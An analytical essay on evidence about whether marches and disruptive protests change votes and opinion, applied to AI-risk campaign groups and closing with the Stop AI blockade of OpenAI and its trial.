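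### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

Wasow (2020) studied protests led by black Americans between 1960 and 1972 and found that counties near peaceful protests shifted towards Democratic presidential candidates by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Riots broke out in many cities after Martin Luther King was murdered in April 1968. Using rainfall that month, Wasow estimated that violent protest reduced the Democratic vote among white people in November's presidential election by about 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.5.

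Wasow proposes news coverage as the explanation. When police or vigilantes attacked peaceful marchers, reporters tended to write about civil rights, which helped the marchers' side. When protesters were violent, even in response to repression, coverage turned to crime and public order, which helped politicians who promised to restore order.

The evidence for this finding is weaker for peaceful protest than for violent protest. Wasow used rainfall only to estimate the effect of violent protest. For peaceful protest, Wasow compared counties that had protests with similar counties that did not, which does not rule out that people marched where opinion was already moving.

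The same doubt applies to *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes* (Mazumder 2018), which draws on more than 150,000 survey respondents and argues that the civil rights protests changed attitudes for decades. That is quite plausible for one of the most successful movements in American history, but a large sample doesn't show whether the protests or the attitudes came first.

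### Other marches and the weather

Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) compared places that had rain with places that stayed dry on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, when Americans held environmental demonstrations across the country. In surveys from 1977 to 1993, people from the dry places were slightly more favourable to environmental protection, though the difference was clear only among those who had been under 20 in 1970. Dry places also had fewer birth defects in the 1980s, possibly because residents had pressed for less pollution. Rain on other days predicted neither result. However, only one of the five pollutants studied, carbon monoxide, showed a clear change, so it is unclear how the demonstrations might have reduced birth defects.

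Larreboure and González (2021) found that bigger Women's Marches in January 2017 raised women candidates' share of the vote in 2018. Rain did not predict turnout at these marches, so the researchers let a statistical procedure choose a combination of weather measures that did. This is legitimate, but it gives them more ways to get a positive result by luck.

Klein Teeselink and Melios (2021) studied the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. They estimated that each extra 1 per cent of a county's population that protested raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.3 points. But when they tested rain in nine other fortnights as placebos, six gave statistically significant results. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, almost a month before the protests began, had nearly the same apparent effect as rain during them. They suggest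 this is because a wet spring often leads to a wet June. That may be part of the explanation, but until it is shown to be the whole explanation, the study can't establish that the protests changed votes.

| Protest | Outcome | Estimated effect, in points | Standard error | Placebo tests or other concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican share of the House vote | +1.55 | 0.69 | Passed |
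| Earth Day, 1970 | Favourable views of environmental protection | +0.90 (under-20s: +1.67) | 0.53 (0.62) | Passed |
| Women's March, 2017 | Share of the vote for women candidates | +2.48 | 0.64 | Rain alone did not predict turnout |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic share of the presidential vote | +2.7 | 1.2 | Failed |
| Violent protests, 1968 | Democratic share among white voters | −5.56 | 2.48 | No comparable evidence for peaceful protest |

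### What the estimates add up to

Michael Dickens reviewed these five studies in 2025, excluding research that showed only a correlation between marches and support. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work.

Only the Tea Party and Women's March studies reported a usable effect per marcher. Dickens combined them and got an average of 12 points of vote share for each 1 per cent of the population that marches, with a standard error of 4. The true average could easily be between about 4 and 20 points.

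Even that range holds only if researchers publish studies that find no effect as readily as those that find one, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. In a 2021 meta-analysis, mostly of laboratory experiments, Orazani and colleagues found that reading about nonviolent protest made people more supportive of the cause, but the effect was 0.39 standard deviations in published studies and 0.22 in unpublished ones. The gap disappeared once they adjusted for the kind of protest, so it may not reflect publication bias. When Dickens tested his own result by adding an imaginary study with no effect for each real one, the average fell to 6.4 points, which chance alone could explain.

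Dickens's 90 per cent confidence that protests work in certain contexts rests only partly on this estimate. He later explained that he was only about 75 per cent confident in the estimate itself, and that the rest of his confidence came from weaker evidence.

It is reasonable to think that marches have some effect, but the figure of 12 points deserves little weight. It averages two different outcomes, a gain for Republicans and a gain for women of both parties. Dickens did not fix his methods in advance and changed several along the way, though he disclosed the changes. One change was to drop the Black Lives Matter study after he noticed the failed placebo tests. He was right to drop it, but doing so raised the average from 7.9 to 12 points.

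His starting point had been a 2022 review by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements. In it, James Özden and Sam Glover estimated that large and unusually influential protest movements can shift votes by 2 to 5 percentage points and public opinion by up to 10. They had medium confidence in both figures, and wrote that most protest movements probably achieve little.

One critic objected that the lab rated its confidence in a claim by counting the studies that supported it. If researchers ran 1,000 studies of a useless tactic, about 50 would look statistically significant by chance, and the lab would then rate the evidence as strong. Özden replied that the lab had also looked for contrary studies, and that all five of its voting studies had found a positive effect in at least some settings, which was extremely unlikely to be luck. This reply works only if those five are a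 fair sample of all the studies researchers attempted. The critic accepted parts of the reply but still found the conclusions overconfident. Dickens thought the lab had been too ready to treat correlations as causes, though he agreed with its overall ratings.

### Fourteen movements and little change

One way to avoid selective publication is to study every large movement in a period, whether or not it seems to have worked. Gethin and Pons (2024) did this for the United States from 2017 to 2022 in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*. They picked out 14 sudden surges from a database of 110,000 protests. These included four Women's Marches, protests for gun control and a climate strike. They then tracked tweets, Google searches and several large surveys, one of which interviewed nearly 500,000 people over 18 months.

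They made three kinds of comparison. In the simplest, they compared the whole country before and after each movement began, but any change could have come from the event people were protesting about rather than from the protests. To reduce this risk, they repeated the comparison using only movements that organisers had planned well ahead, such as the Women's Marches. They also compared counties with and without protests. This removes the influence of anything that affected the whole country equally, but also any effect the protests had on people who saw them on television elsewhere.

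The protests drew attention. Tweets and searches about the protesters' issue jumped on the first day, then returned to normal within about two weeks. The share of Americans who named the issue as one of the country's most important problems rose too, and took three or four months to return to normal. For the movements planned in advance, this rise was a third as large and lasted a month.

Gethin and Pons compared counties with and without protests and could rule out an average change in policy opinions of more than 1 percentage point. They also found no general effect on whether people intended to vote or would consider voting for Donald Trump in 2020.

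The Floyd protests were the exception. Liberal answers to questions about race rose by about 4 points nationally, and the share of people who would consider voting for Trump fell by 2 or 3 points. The effects were much weaker when counties were compared and did not hold up in every robustness check, so the killing, which millions watched on video, may have caused most of the change. *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence* (Reny and Newman, 2021) found that views of the police quickly became less favourable among liberals and people with low racial prejudice but changed little among conservatives and more prejudiced people.

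Size does not explain why the Floyd protests were an exception. The first Women's March drew more than 4 million people, more than Gethin and Pons's data record for the first two weeks of the Floyd protests, but had no consistent effect on opinion. Gethin and Pons suggest that intense media coverage may have made the difference. Their revised version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, adds official election results and the work of legislators, and again finds minimal effects apart from the Floyd protests, which also led to more legislative activity on race. They suggest there that protests which break rules achieve more than orderly ones, but that is a lot to infer from one movement.

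They also found, reassuringly for organisers, that protests generally do not cause a backlash unless they become violent.

### Whether the studies conflict

Dickens's review suggests that marches work, but Gethin and Pons suggest that most don't. Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. The Women's March study measured votes for women candidates, while Gethin and Pons measured whether people's views on gender had changed. A march could easily inspire women to run for office, and their supporters to turn out, without changing anyone's views.

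This explanation is only partial, because Madestam and colleagues found changes in attitudes as well as votes, and the revised work by Gethin and Pons covers both.

The margins of error explain more of the difference between the studies. The 5.7-point rise in strong support for the Tea Party has a standard error of 2.5, so the true figure could be below 1 point, which is about the largest change in policy views that Gethin and Pons's data allow. The 1.55-point gain in the Republican vote could be as small as 0.2. The first version of Gethin and Pons's paper could rule out a change of more than 1 point in national support for Trump between the periods before and after the protests began. But its comparison between counties, which is closer to the Tea Party study's method, could rule out only changes of more than about 3 points, so it could have missed an effect the size of the Tea Party's.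 Both sets of results are about what one would expect if a typical large movement shifts votes and opinions by about half a point, which would still be enough to decide close elections.

The movements themselves may also differ. The Tea Party rallies launched a movement whose members then organised locally for an election 18 months away. According to Gethin and Pons, many recent movements spread quickly through social media and lacked stable leaders or organisations to keep them going.

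Gethin and Pons have better evidence than the Tea Party study on what a typical large movement achieves, because they did not choose their cases for being famous. Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2023) warn in *Protests*, a review of research by economists, that scholars prefer to study large and successful protests, which could seriously distort their conclusions. The Tea Party study is better evidence that a movement can sometimes achieve much more than is typical.

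### From half a million marchers to 300

None of these studies covered a protest about AI, and applying their estimates to one gives odd results. A march in London in February 2026 had about 300 people at its peak, or 0.0033 per cent of the city's roughly 9 million residents. Multiplying that share by Dickens's 12 points gives a shift of 0.04 percentage points, or one Londoner in 2,500.

No poll could detect such a small change. To have a good chance of seeing it, researchers would need to survey about 25 million people before the march and another 25 million afterwards. Polls therefore can't show organisers or critics whether a march of this size succeeded or failed.

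The 0.04 is not a sensible estimate. The Tea Party figure measures the effect of a few more people joining a local rally on a day when more than 500 other rallies were making national news. People in rainy and dry counties alike saw that news, so its effect cancels out when the counties are compared. The figure therefore does not measure the difference between having a small movement and having none.

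A movement's first 300 marchers could have less effect than 300 extra marchers at a huge event, if newspapers and politicians ignore protests below a certain size. They could also have more effect, because people learn from the first march that somebody is worried and learn almost nothing new from the five-hundredth. The natural experiments can't settle this because they all concern nationwide protests. Even the smallest movements that Gethin and Pons studied drew tens of thousands of people or close to it, and Social Change Lab says there is almost no research on small protests.

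Britain would need nearly 100,000 marchers on one day to match the lower estimate of the Tea Party's turnout as a share of the population. The highest estimate for any British march over AI is 1,000. Cantoni and colleagues found that Britain is among the most under-studied countries relative to how many protests it has, and that the United States is the most over-studied.

Party politics is another obstacle. People who agreed with the Tea Party could vote Republican, and Republican politicians had good reason to court them. Someone persuaded by a march for a global pause on frontier AI has no obvious party to vote for, so there may be no vote share for the march to change. Madestam and colleagues attribute the rallies' effect on Congress to politicians following voters to the right in order to be re-elected. Politicians could respond to AI marches in the same way only if enough voters cared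 about AI when choosing a candidate.

The demands differ too. Dickens notes that a cause that draws large protests across a whole country can't be far outside what people already consider reasonable, and that a more radical demand might be more likely to backfire. A conditional pause may be mild enough to avoid a backlash, but Stop AI's plan to destroy every model at the level of GPT-4 probably isn't.

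But the discouraging results may not carry over to AI either. Most of the movements Gethin and Pons studied concerned issues such as guns, immigration and racism, on which most Americans had made up their minds years before. Fewer people have a settled view on whether AI could cause human extinction. Although nobody has tested this, two weeks of attention might plausibly do more for an unfamiliar idea than for a familiar one, because some of the people who look it up will be reading the arguments for the first time.

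Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Dickens that his findings would not have influenced her much even if they had shown no effect, or a huge one. She sees marches as a form of persuasion, like an article or an interview, and as a way for people to show commitment and build a movement. She has a point, since vote shares measure none of this. But a campaigner who would keep marching whatever the studies found needs another way to tell whether marches are working.

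If rallies matter mainly because people meet there and go on to organise, as Madestam and colleagues believe from their study of the Tea Party, then a march of 300 can succeed without changing any onlooker's mind. PauseAI UK could check this by recording how many people at each march are new and how many of them are still active six months later.

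## Whether disruption helps or harms the cause

A group too small to hold a large march can still get news coverage by disrupting traffic or public events. From 2022 to 2025, members of the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked roads, interrupted sports matches and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting to get the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects.

People who argue about whether disruptive tactics work often mean different things by "work", and evidence that a tactic achieves one of them is weak evidence that it achieves the others. A protest can win attention for an issue while making the public dislike the protesters. People who dislike the protesters may still support their cause, or may turn to a more moderate group that wants much the same thing.

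### Attention

Disruption is very good at getting attention. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) counted mentions in British newspapers over three years and found that Just Stop Oil got far more than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion. In April 2023 Just Stop Oil got more coverage than Extinction Rebellion, even though Extinction Rebellion, which had moved away from disruption, held a London march that month at least a hundred times as large as any Just Stop Oil protest.

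Some of this attention went to the issues behind the protests. Insulate Britain, a group that wanted better home insulation, began protesting in September 2021, and mentions of "insulation" in British newspapers doubled in the following months, according to Energy Monitor. Newspapers ran 106 articles mentioning oil or gas licences in March 2023 and 1,304 that August, after Just Stop Oil had disrupted Wimbledon and other events over the summer. But the government was also defending new licences that summer, which would have made news without any protest. Berglund and colleagues do not treat the correlation as proof.

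Most of the coverage was about the protesters. Just Stop Oil was asking for an end to new oil licences, but only about 14 per cent of the articles that mentioned the group also mentioned licences. Even the *Guardian*, which was fairly sympathetic, stated the demand clearly in 19 of 27 articles in April 2022 but in only 2 of 34 in June 2023. When Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people in July 2023, 83 per cent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. The group's name probably added to the confusion, because it sounds like a call for everyone to stop using oil at once. Stop AI has less of this problem because its name summarises its demand fairly well.

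### Opinion of the protesters and of their cause

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) takes its title from the finding that tactics that win attention can also lower support for the people who use them. The paper reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. Some participants learned about a moderate protest and others about an extreme one, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Participants supported the movement less when it used extreme tactics. In five of the six experiments, their negative reactions also reduced their support for the cause itself.

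James Özden, who co-wrote Social Change Lab's review of protest research, thinks this design leaves out the main advantage of disruption, which is publicity. Everyone in an experiment sees the protest they are assigned, but outside the experiment hardly anybody hears about an ordinary march. He argues in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that an extreme action could win less support per viewer but more overall, because so many more people see it.

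A larger audience helps the cause only if the average viewer becomes more supportive. If a blockade puts people off, reaching more of them does more harm. To find out which happens, a study has to compare people who read about a blockade with people who read about no protest. Comparing a blockade with a march isn't enough, because both might raise support or both might lower it.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people in France. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme actions lowered support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The more extreme the action, the more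 it lowered support. The occupation, which most resembles Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI, was the mildest of the three extreme actions, so it presumably did the least harm.

Two other climate experiments found no such harm to the cause. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes work by the psychologist Jarren Nylund and colleagues with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade in which activists also sprayed paint on the building. In both studies, those who read about the blockade considered the activists less moral and supported them less than those who read about the rally. But in the British study, they were also more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it.

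Participants in Nylund's study judged a blockade of a fossil fuel company's headquarters as harshly as one of a shop, perhaps because they saw the company's employees as ordinary people. Nylund had expected them to judge the headquarters blockade less harshly. The result suggests that the public may not forgive a blockade at an AI company more readily than one on a road.

In the other experiment, *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) used a fictional news report about a climate protest next to the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in a park, and in another they blocked the street beside it, so the comparison isolated the effect of obstruction. Among 1,698 participants, average support for the protesters' actions was 8.0 out of 11 for the park and 5.9 for the blocked street. Support for their demands was about the same in both versions.

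A third version added a bystander who used force against the protesters. Biggs's idea of unequal harm suggests this should have won them some sympathy, but support for their actions was no higher, at 5.6. The violence was mild because Joly and colleagues thought it unethical to show participants anything worse.

These results conflict less than they seem to. If the German experiment split its 1,698 participants evenly into three groups, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of at least about a sixth of a standard deviation. The French experiment, if its five groups were equal, could detect differences of about a tenth. A small loss of support for the cause could therefore show up in France and go unnoticed in Germany.

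The German participants also leaned left and had already seen a lot of news about road blockades. Nearly a quarter of those who read about the demonstration in the park later recalled that the protesters had blocked a street. The increase in concern that Nylund found is harder to dismiss, but it comes from one study of 511 people. Disruption probably makes protesters much less popular and slightly reduces support for their cause among people who see it.

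Violence harms a cause more clearly than obstruction does. Connor Huff and Dominika Kruszewska surveyed about 2,000 Polish adults, who heard about organisations that used demonstrations, occupations or bombs. People were about 30 per cent less likely to want the government to negotiate with an organisation that used bombs than with one that occupied buildings, according to Epicenter's *Banners, Barricades, and Bombs*. Occupations did not do significantly worse than demonstrations, according to Joly and colleagues' summary of the study.

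The meta-analysis by Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021), *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support*, pooled 16 results from 4,598 people. Support was a quarter of a standard deviation higher for nonviolent movements than for violent ones, so a random person who had read about a nonviolent movement would be more supportive than a random person who had read about a violent one about 57 per cent of the time. Compared with a neutral baseline, violence had almost no effect on people's willingness to help. Wasow found a much larger penalty for violence after the riots of 1968, but living near a riot is very different from reading about one in a survey.

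The evidence on animal protests is less encouraging than that on climate protests. A 2018 report by Animal Charity Evaluators, which advises donors, found mixed and often negative short-term effects. But Dickens points out in *Do protests work?* that the report included few studies and no natural experiments. Animal campaigners also have a harder audience to persuade, because most people eat meat and would have to change their own habits, whereas a limit on oil licences would affect them less directly.

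### Whether moderate groups benefit

A radical flank effect occurs when a movement's more extreme groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. The extreme groups can make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they can damage the whole movement's reputation.

The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). He concluded that radical activity had brought moderate organisations more money from white donors. But radicals and donors may both have been responding to the same events, and groups sometimes turn radical because moderates are already doing well.

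Experiments can rule this out. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about one group in a movement, then about a moderate group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group was the same for everyone, but the researchers varied whether the first group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics.

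In the animal rights experiment, activists with radical tactics blocked traffic and poured animals' blood and entrails over streets and meat lorries. Average support for them was 2.99, compared with 3.94 for activists who held marches and teach-ins. Support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 when the other group used radical tactics, so the moderates gained about a quarter as much as the radicals lost. In the climate experiment, the radicals damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars, and support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. Neither experiment found any loss of support for the wider cause.

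Radical aims had no clear effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. Only radical tactics did.

Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge makes a contrast more likely. Outside an experiment, people may hear about a moderate group months after a blockade, and by then they may remember only that climate activists annoyed them. The French and German experiments also looked for a benefit to moderate groups but did not find one.

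| Experiment | Disruption compared with | Support for the protesters | Support for the cause | Support for moderate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Milder protest | Lower | Lower in five of six studies | Not tested |
| Nylund and colleagues, Britain | Peaceful rally | Lower | Concern higher | Not tested |
| Joly and colleagues | Demonstration in a park | Lower for their actions | No clear change | No clear change |
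| *Extreme Protest Tactics* | No protest | Lower | Lower | No gain |
| Simpson and colleagues | Marches and teach-ins | Lower | No clear change | Higher |

The best-known field evidence comes from a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil climbed gantries to stop traffic on the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov interview the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth's goals rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent, and overall support for the organisation from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2024.

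The blockades were one of several possible causes. COP27, that year's United Nations climate summit, opened the day before they began. News of the protest reached almost the whole country, so researchers had no comparison group of similar Britons who had missed it. Being interviewed may have made people pay more attention to climate news. The questions also put the radical and moderate groups side by side, much as Simpson's experiments did.

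To get around some of these problems, the researchers looked at how individuals had changed. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth, and this was unlikely to be chance. People who followed the summit closely might simply have noticed both groups more, but in that case their support for climate policies should have risen too. Social Change Lab found no link between growing awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for those policies, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

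Even if growing awareness did cause the change, it explains only about a third of it. Awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 of the total 0.06-point rise in support. Applying the same share to the headline increase of 3.3 percentage points would attribute about one point to Just Stop Oil.

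The survey also found weak signs of polarisation. As people heard more about Just Stop Oil, those who already disliked Friends of the Earth tended to support climate policies less, while Friends of the Earth supporters tended to support them more. Other researchers found a similar split in Germany. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments about Last Generation and the more moderate Fridays for Future.

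When Last Generation had been in the news a lot over the previous 30 days, articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future. Comments on left-leaning sites were also more favourable, but those on right-leaning sites were more hostile. The gains did not last over longer periods. People who comment on news sites are not typical of the public, but the finding suggests that a survey taken a week after a blockade may measure an effect that soon fades.

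In a 2025 review, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, Chamberlain and Madsen found that radical flanks sometimes help moderates and sometimes harm them. They thought harm was more likely when radicals use violence. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) studied nonviolent campaigns that had armed groups fighting alongside them. The armed groups did not make the campaigns more likely to succeed, and seemed to reduce participation.

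### Does it matter if the public dislikes the protesters?

Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, Insulate Britain and Just Stop Oil, argues that public disapproval of a method matters little if the cause benefits. He could be right even if the cause loses some support, because politicians have little reason to act on an opinion that doesn't affect how people vote.

Suppose that 60 per cent of voters favour a policy and 30 per cent oppose it, but only 5 per cent of each side care enough to let it decide their vote. Then 3 per cent of the electorate vote for the policy and 1.5 per cent vote against it, a lead of 1.5 points. A blockade annoys people, so support falls to 58 per cent and opposition rises to 32 per cent, but 10 per cent of each side now vote on the issue. That means 5.8 per cent vote for the policy and 3.2 per cent vote against it, so its lead grows to 2.6 points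 even though fewer people favour it.

The same blockade does harm if the policy starts out unpopular. With 30 per cent in favour and 60 per cent opposed, it would turn a deficit of 1.5 points into one of 3.4. Hallam's argument therefore works best for a cause that most people already support but rarely think about. It also assumes that a blockade doesn't mobilise opponents more than supporters.

Just Stop Oil's record partly supports Hallam. Waging Nonviolence reports that Social Change Lab's polling in April 2022 found no fall in support for climate policy, although only about 18 per cent of people backed the protests. Just Stop Oil emphasised that 58 per cent supported its demands after its protests that spring. In a later survey, Berglund and colleagues found that only 16 per cent of people viewed the group favourably, but 82 per cent still thought climate change was an important issue.

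Opinion on the group's actual demand was less steady. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. Conservative voters accounted for most of the change. Berglund and colleagues attribute it to the government's arguments about energy security, since few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. But ministers were also calling Labour the "political wing" of Just Stop Oil, an insult that worked only because the group was unpopular, and it is hard to say how much that contributed to the change.

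By February 2025, supporters of a ban again outnumbered opponents. The new Labour government had adopted the ban as policy, and Just Stop Oil announced in March that it had won and would stop its disruptive protests. The group may have helped by forcing both main parties to take a public position, but nobody can tell whether Labour would have chosen differently without it.

Being disliked did affect the protesters' own freedom. When Berglund and colleagues asked about nonviolent but disruptive protest in general, only 29 per cent favoured prison. A 2024 survey that named Just Stop Oil found majority support for the harsh sentences its members had received. That July, a court had sentenced Hallam and four other members to four to five years each. The Conservative government had also cited the group to justify stricter protest laws, which apply to campaigners for every cause.

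Some donors fund disruptive groups despite their unpopularity. The US-based Climate Emergency Fund has partly funded Just Stop Oil and similar groups elsewhere. A donor who cares only about climate policy can accept a grantee's unpopularity more easily than an organisation that depends on public goodwill for its members and income can.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

These studies all concerned other causes, so they don't directly estimate the effect of disruptive protest over AI risk. Some of the conditions that protected the climate cause are missing for AI.

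Nylund suggests that support for climate action survives dislike of activists because the problem is so widely recognised. Polls in the United States and Britain generally find that most people want tighter rules on AI, which is the kind of agreement Hallam's argument depends on. But many of those people have probably thought very little about the issue, and a global pause is a much bigger demand than tighter rules. Attention to Stop AI's full proposal could easily do its cause more harm than good.

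The public's unfamiliarity with AI risk could also help protesters. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, a study of Germany, found that concern rose after protests, with no sign of a backlash from confrontational ones. The protests seemed to work best when the public was not yet widely aware of the consequences of climate change. Awareness of extinction risk from AI may be at a similar stage.

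But Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that the evidence of harm from disruption comes mostly from experiments with fictional groups, while studies of real groups tend to find neutral or positive effects. They think people may react badly at first and then soften as they get used to the protesters. Most people who read about a blockade by Stop AI will be meeting the group for the first time, so the experiments may be a better guide to their initial reaction than Just Stop Oil's record. Huff and Kruszewska likewise expect their results to apply best to new organisations and to issues on which the public is undecided.

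AI campaigners also lack an equivalent of Friends of the Earth, which half of Britons already supported before the M25 blockades. PauseAI is the obvious moderate group to benefit from Stop AI's law-breaking, but most of the public has probably never heard of it. It could still benefit, because the moderate groups in Simpson's experiments were fictional and so equally unknown to participants. Those participants, however, read about the moderates straight after the radicals, so a blockade by Stop AI would be most likely to help PauseAI if the same news report described both.

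Stop AI's more extreme demands would probably not be enough to make PauseAI look moderate, since radical aims had no clear effect in Simpson's experiments. The difference in tactics would have to create that impression, and people would have to notice that there are two groups. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain more if they openly distance themselves from radicals, and less if opponents can persuade the public that the two are one organisation. Elmore made a good start on creating that distance by expelling the people who wanted to break the law. But marching in the same coalition in San Francisco in July 2026 made the distinction harder to see, and the groups' names are easy to mix up.

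## Breaking the law openly: the OpenAI blockade, the trial and the shadow of violence

Between October 2024 and February 2025, members of Stop AI repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices in what they called civil disobedience. Prosecutors called it trespass, and in 2026 a jury had to decide whether fear of AI excused one of the protesters.

### What justifies breaking the law

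Martin Luther King wrote his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* in April 1963, in reply to eight white clergymen who had called his protests unwise and untimely. He described four steps: establish the facts, negotiate, prepare to take blows without hitting back, and only then act. In Birmingham, shopkeepers had promised to take down humiliating racial signs, but most stayed up or soon returned. King wrote that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly, lovingly and with a willingness to accept the penalty.

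The philosopher John Rawls set stricter conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that civil disobedience had to be public, nonviolent and conscientious. He thought it was justified in a broadly just democracy if the injustice was substantial and clear and ordinary appeals to the majority had failed. He also thought that groups with equally good claims should hold back if so many of them were breaking the law at once that respect for it might collapse. In his view, protesters could break a law they did not oppose, so Stop AI did not have to object to trespass law.

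Stop AI met the condition of openness, since its members sat in front of the doors and waited for the police. They also hurt nobody, as far as reports of the trial show. But Rawls thought that interfering with other people's liberties makes an act less clearly civil, and padlocking a door interferes with the liberty of anyone who wants to go through it.

Not all the protesters accepted the penalty. Wynd Kaufmyn, the member who stood trial, said beforehand that she would accept the consequences and later turned herself in to serve her sentence. Guido Reichstadter went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. Sam Kirchner missed a court hearing and disappeared.

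Stop AI's protesters had probably not exhausted other means. By February 2025 PauseAI had campaigned lawfully for less than two years, and its London protests had drawn about 20 people each. Ordinary appeals had failed mostly because hardly anyone had heard them. Stop AI's American members could also vote, unlike most black residents of Birmingham in 1963.

Rawls's demand for a clear injustice is the biggest obstacle to justifying civil disobedience over AI risk. He had in mind wrongs that anyone can see, such as denying a minority the vote. He advised against civil disobedience over economic policy because judging such policy takes theory and statistics on which reasonable people differ, and the danger from future AI is at least as disputed.

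The protesters' best reply came from David Krueger, an AI researcher whose nonprofit, Evitable, is loosely affiliated with Stop AI. He said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent does seem unjust, even if nobody dies. But this argument will only persuade people who already believe that AI poses such a risk.

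### The chained doors and the subpoena

Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, had already spent short periods in jail for protests over nuclear disarmament and international conflicts, according to NDTV. On Saturday, 22 February 2025, she and other members of Stop AI chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it.

The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors* (2026) gives the prosecution's account of what followed. OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, the officers cited them and cut the chain. Like Laurie Pritchett's orderly arrests in Albany, this response gave the protesters no police violence to show the public. The offer to move also let the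 prosecution point to a lawful alternative.

Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. Under California's penal code, the last charge also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after a warning, so it does not necessarily imply a riot.

She was originally due to stand trial with Reichstadter and Kirchner. Goldman reported that in November 2025 a member of the defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The defence presumably hoped to question Altman about remarks such as his statement that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". Kaufmyn gave that statement as one of her reasons for the blockade.

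A judge quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn said her lawyers hoped to reissue it, but she later singled out Stuart Russell's expert testimony. Serving Altman in public had already made national news. Reichstadter, quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, said the blockades had "gotten attention around the world" and were the reason Altman received a subpoena.

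### The necessity defence

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, the legal claim that a crime was justified because it was needed to prevent a greater harm. The textbook case is a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. Under California's standard jury instruction, defendants have to prove that each of these was more likely than not:

1. They acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else.
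2. They had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Their acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
4. They actually believed that the acts were necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed so too.
6. They had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

Kaufmyn could easily show that she was sincere, and she had obviously not helped to build frontier AI. A chained door creates some danger if people inside need to get out quickly, but much less than the end of humanity. It was harder to show that there was an emergency, that she had no adequate legal alternative, and that a reasonable person would also have believed the blockade was necessary.

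Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, testified for the defence. He spoke about how difficult it is to guarantee that future advanced systems will be safe, according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*. His testimony helps to show that a reasonable person could fear the technology, but it is much weaker evidence of an emergency on 22 February 2025.

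An invented figure helps explain why the protesters' view of the blockade differs so much from the legal one. Suppose that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years, spread evenly over that time. The chance on any one day is then about 1 in 36,500, or roughly 220,000 expected deaths a day in a population of eight billion. Anyone who believes this will think a padlock trivial by comparison. But the legal question is whether the padlock was necessary to prevent those deaths. Blocking one entrance for part of a Saturday could at most have delayed one company very slightly, while its rivals carried on.

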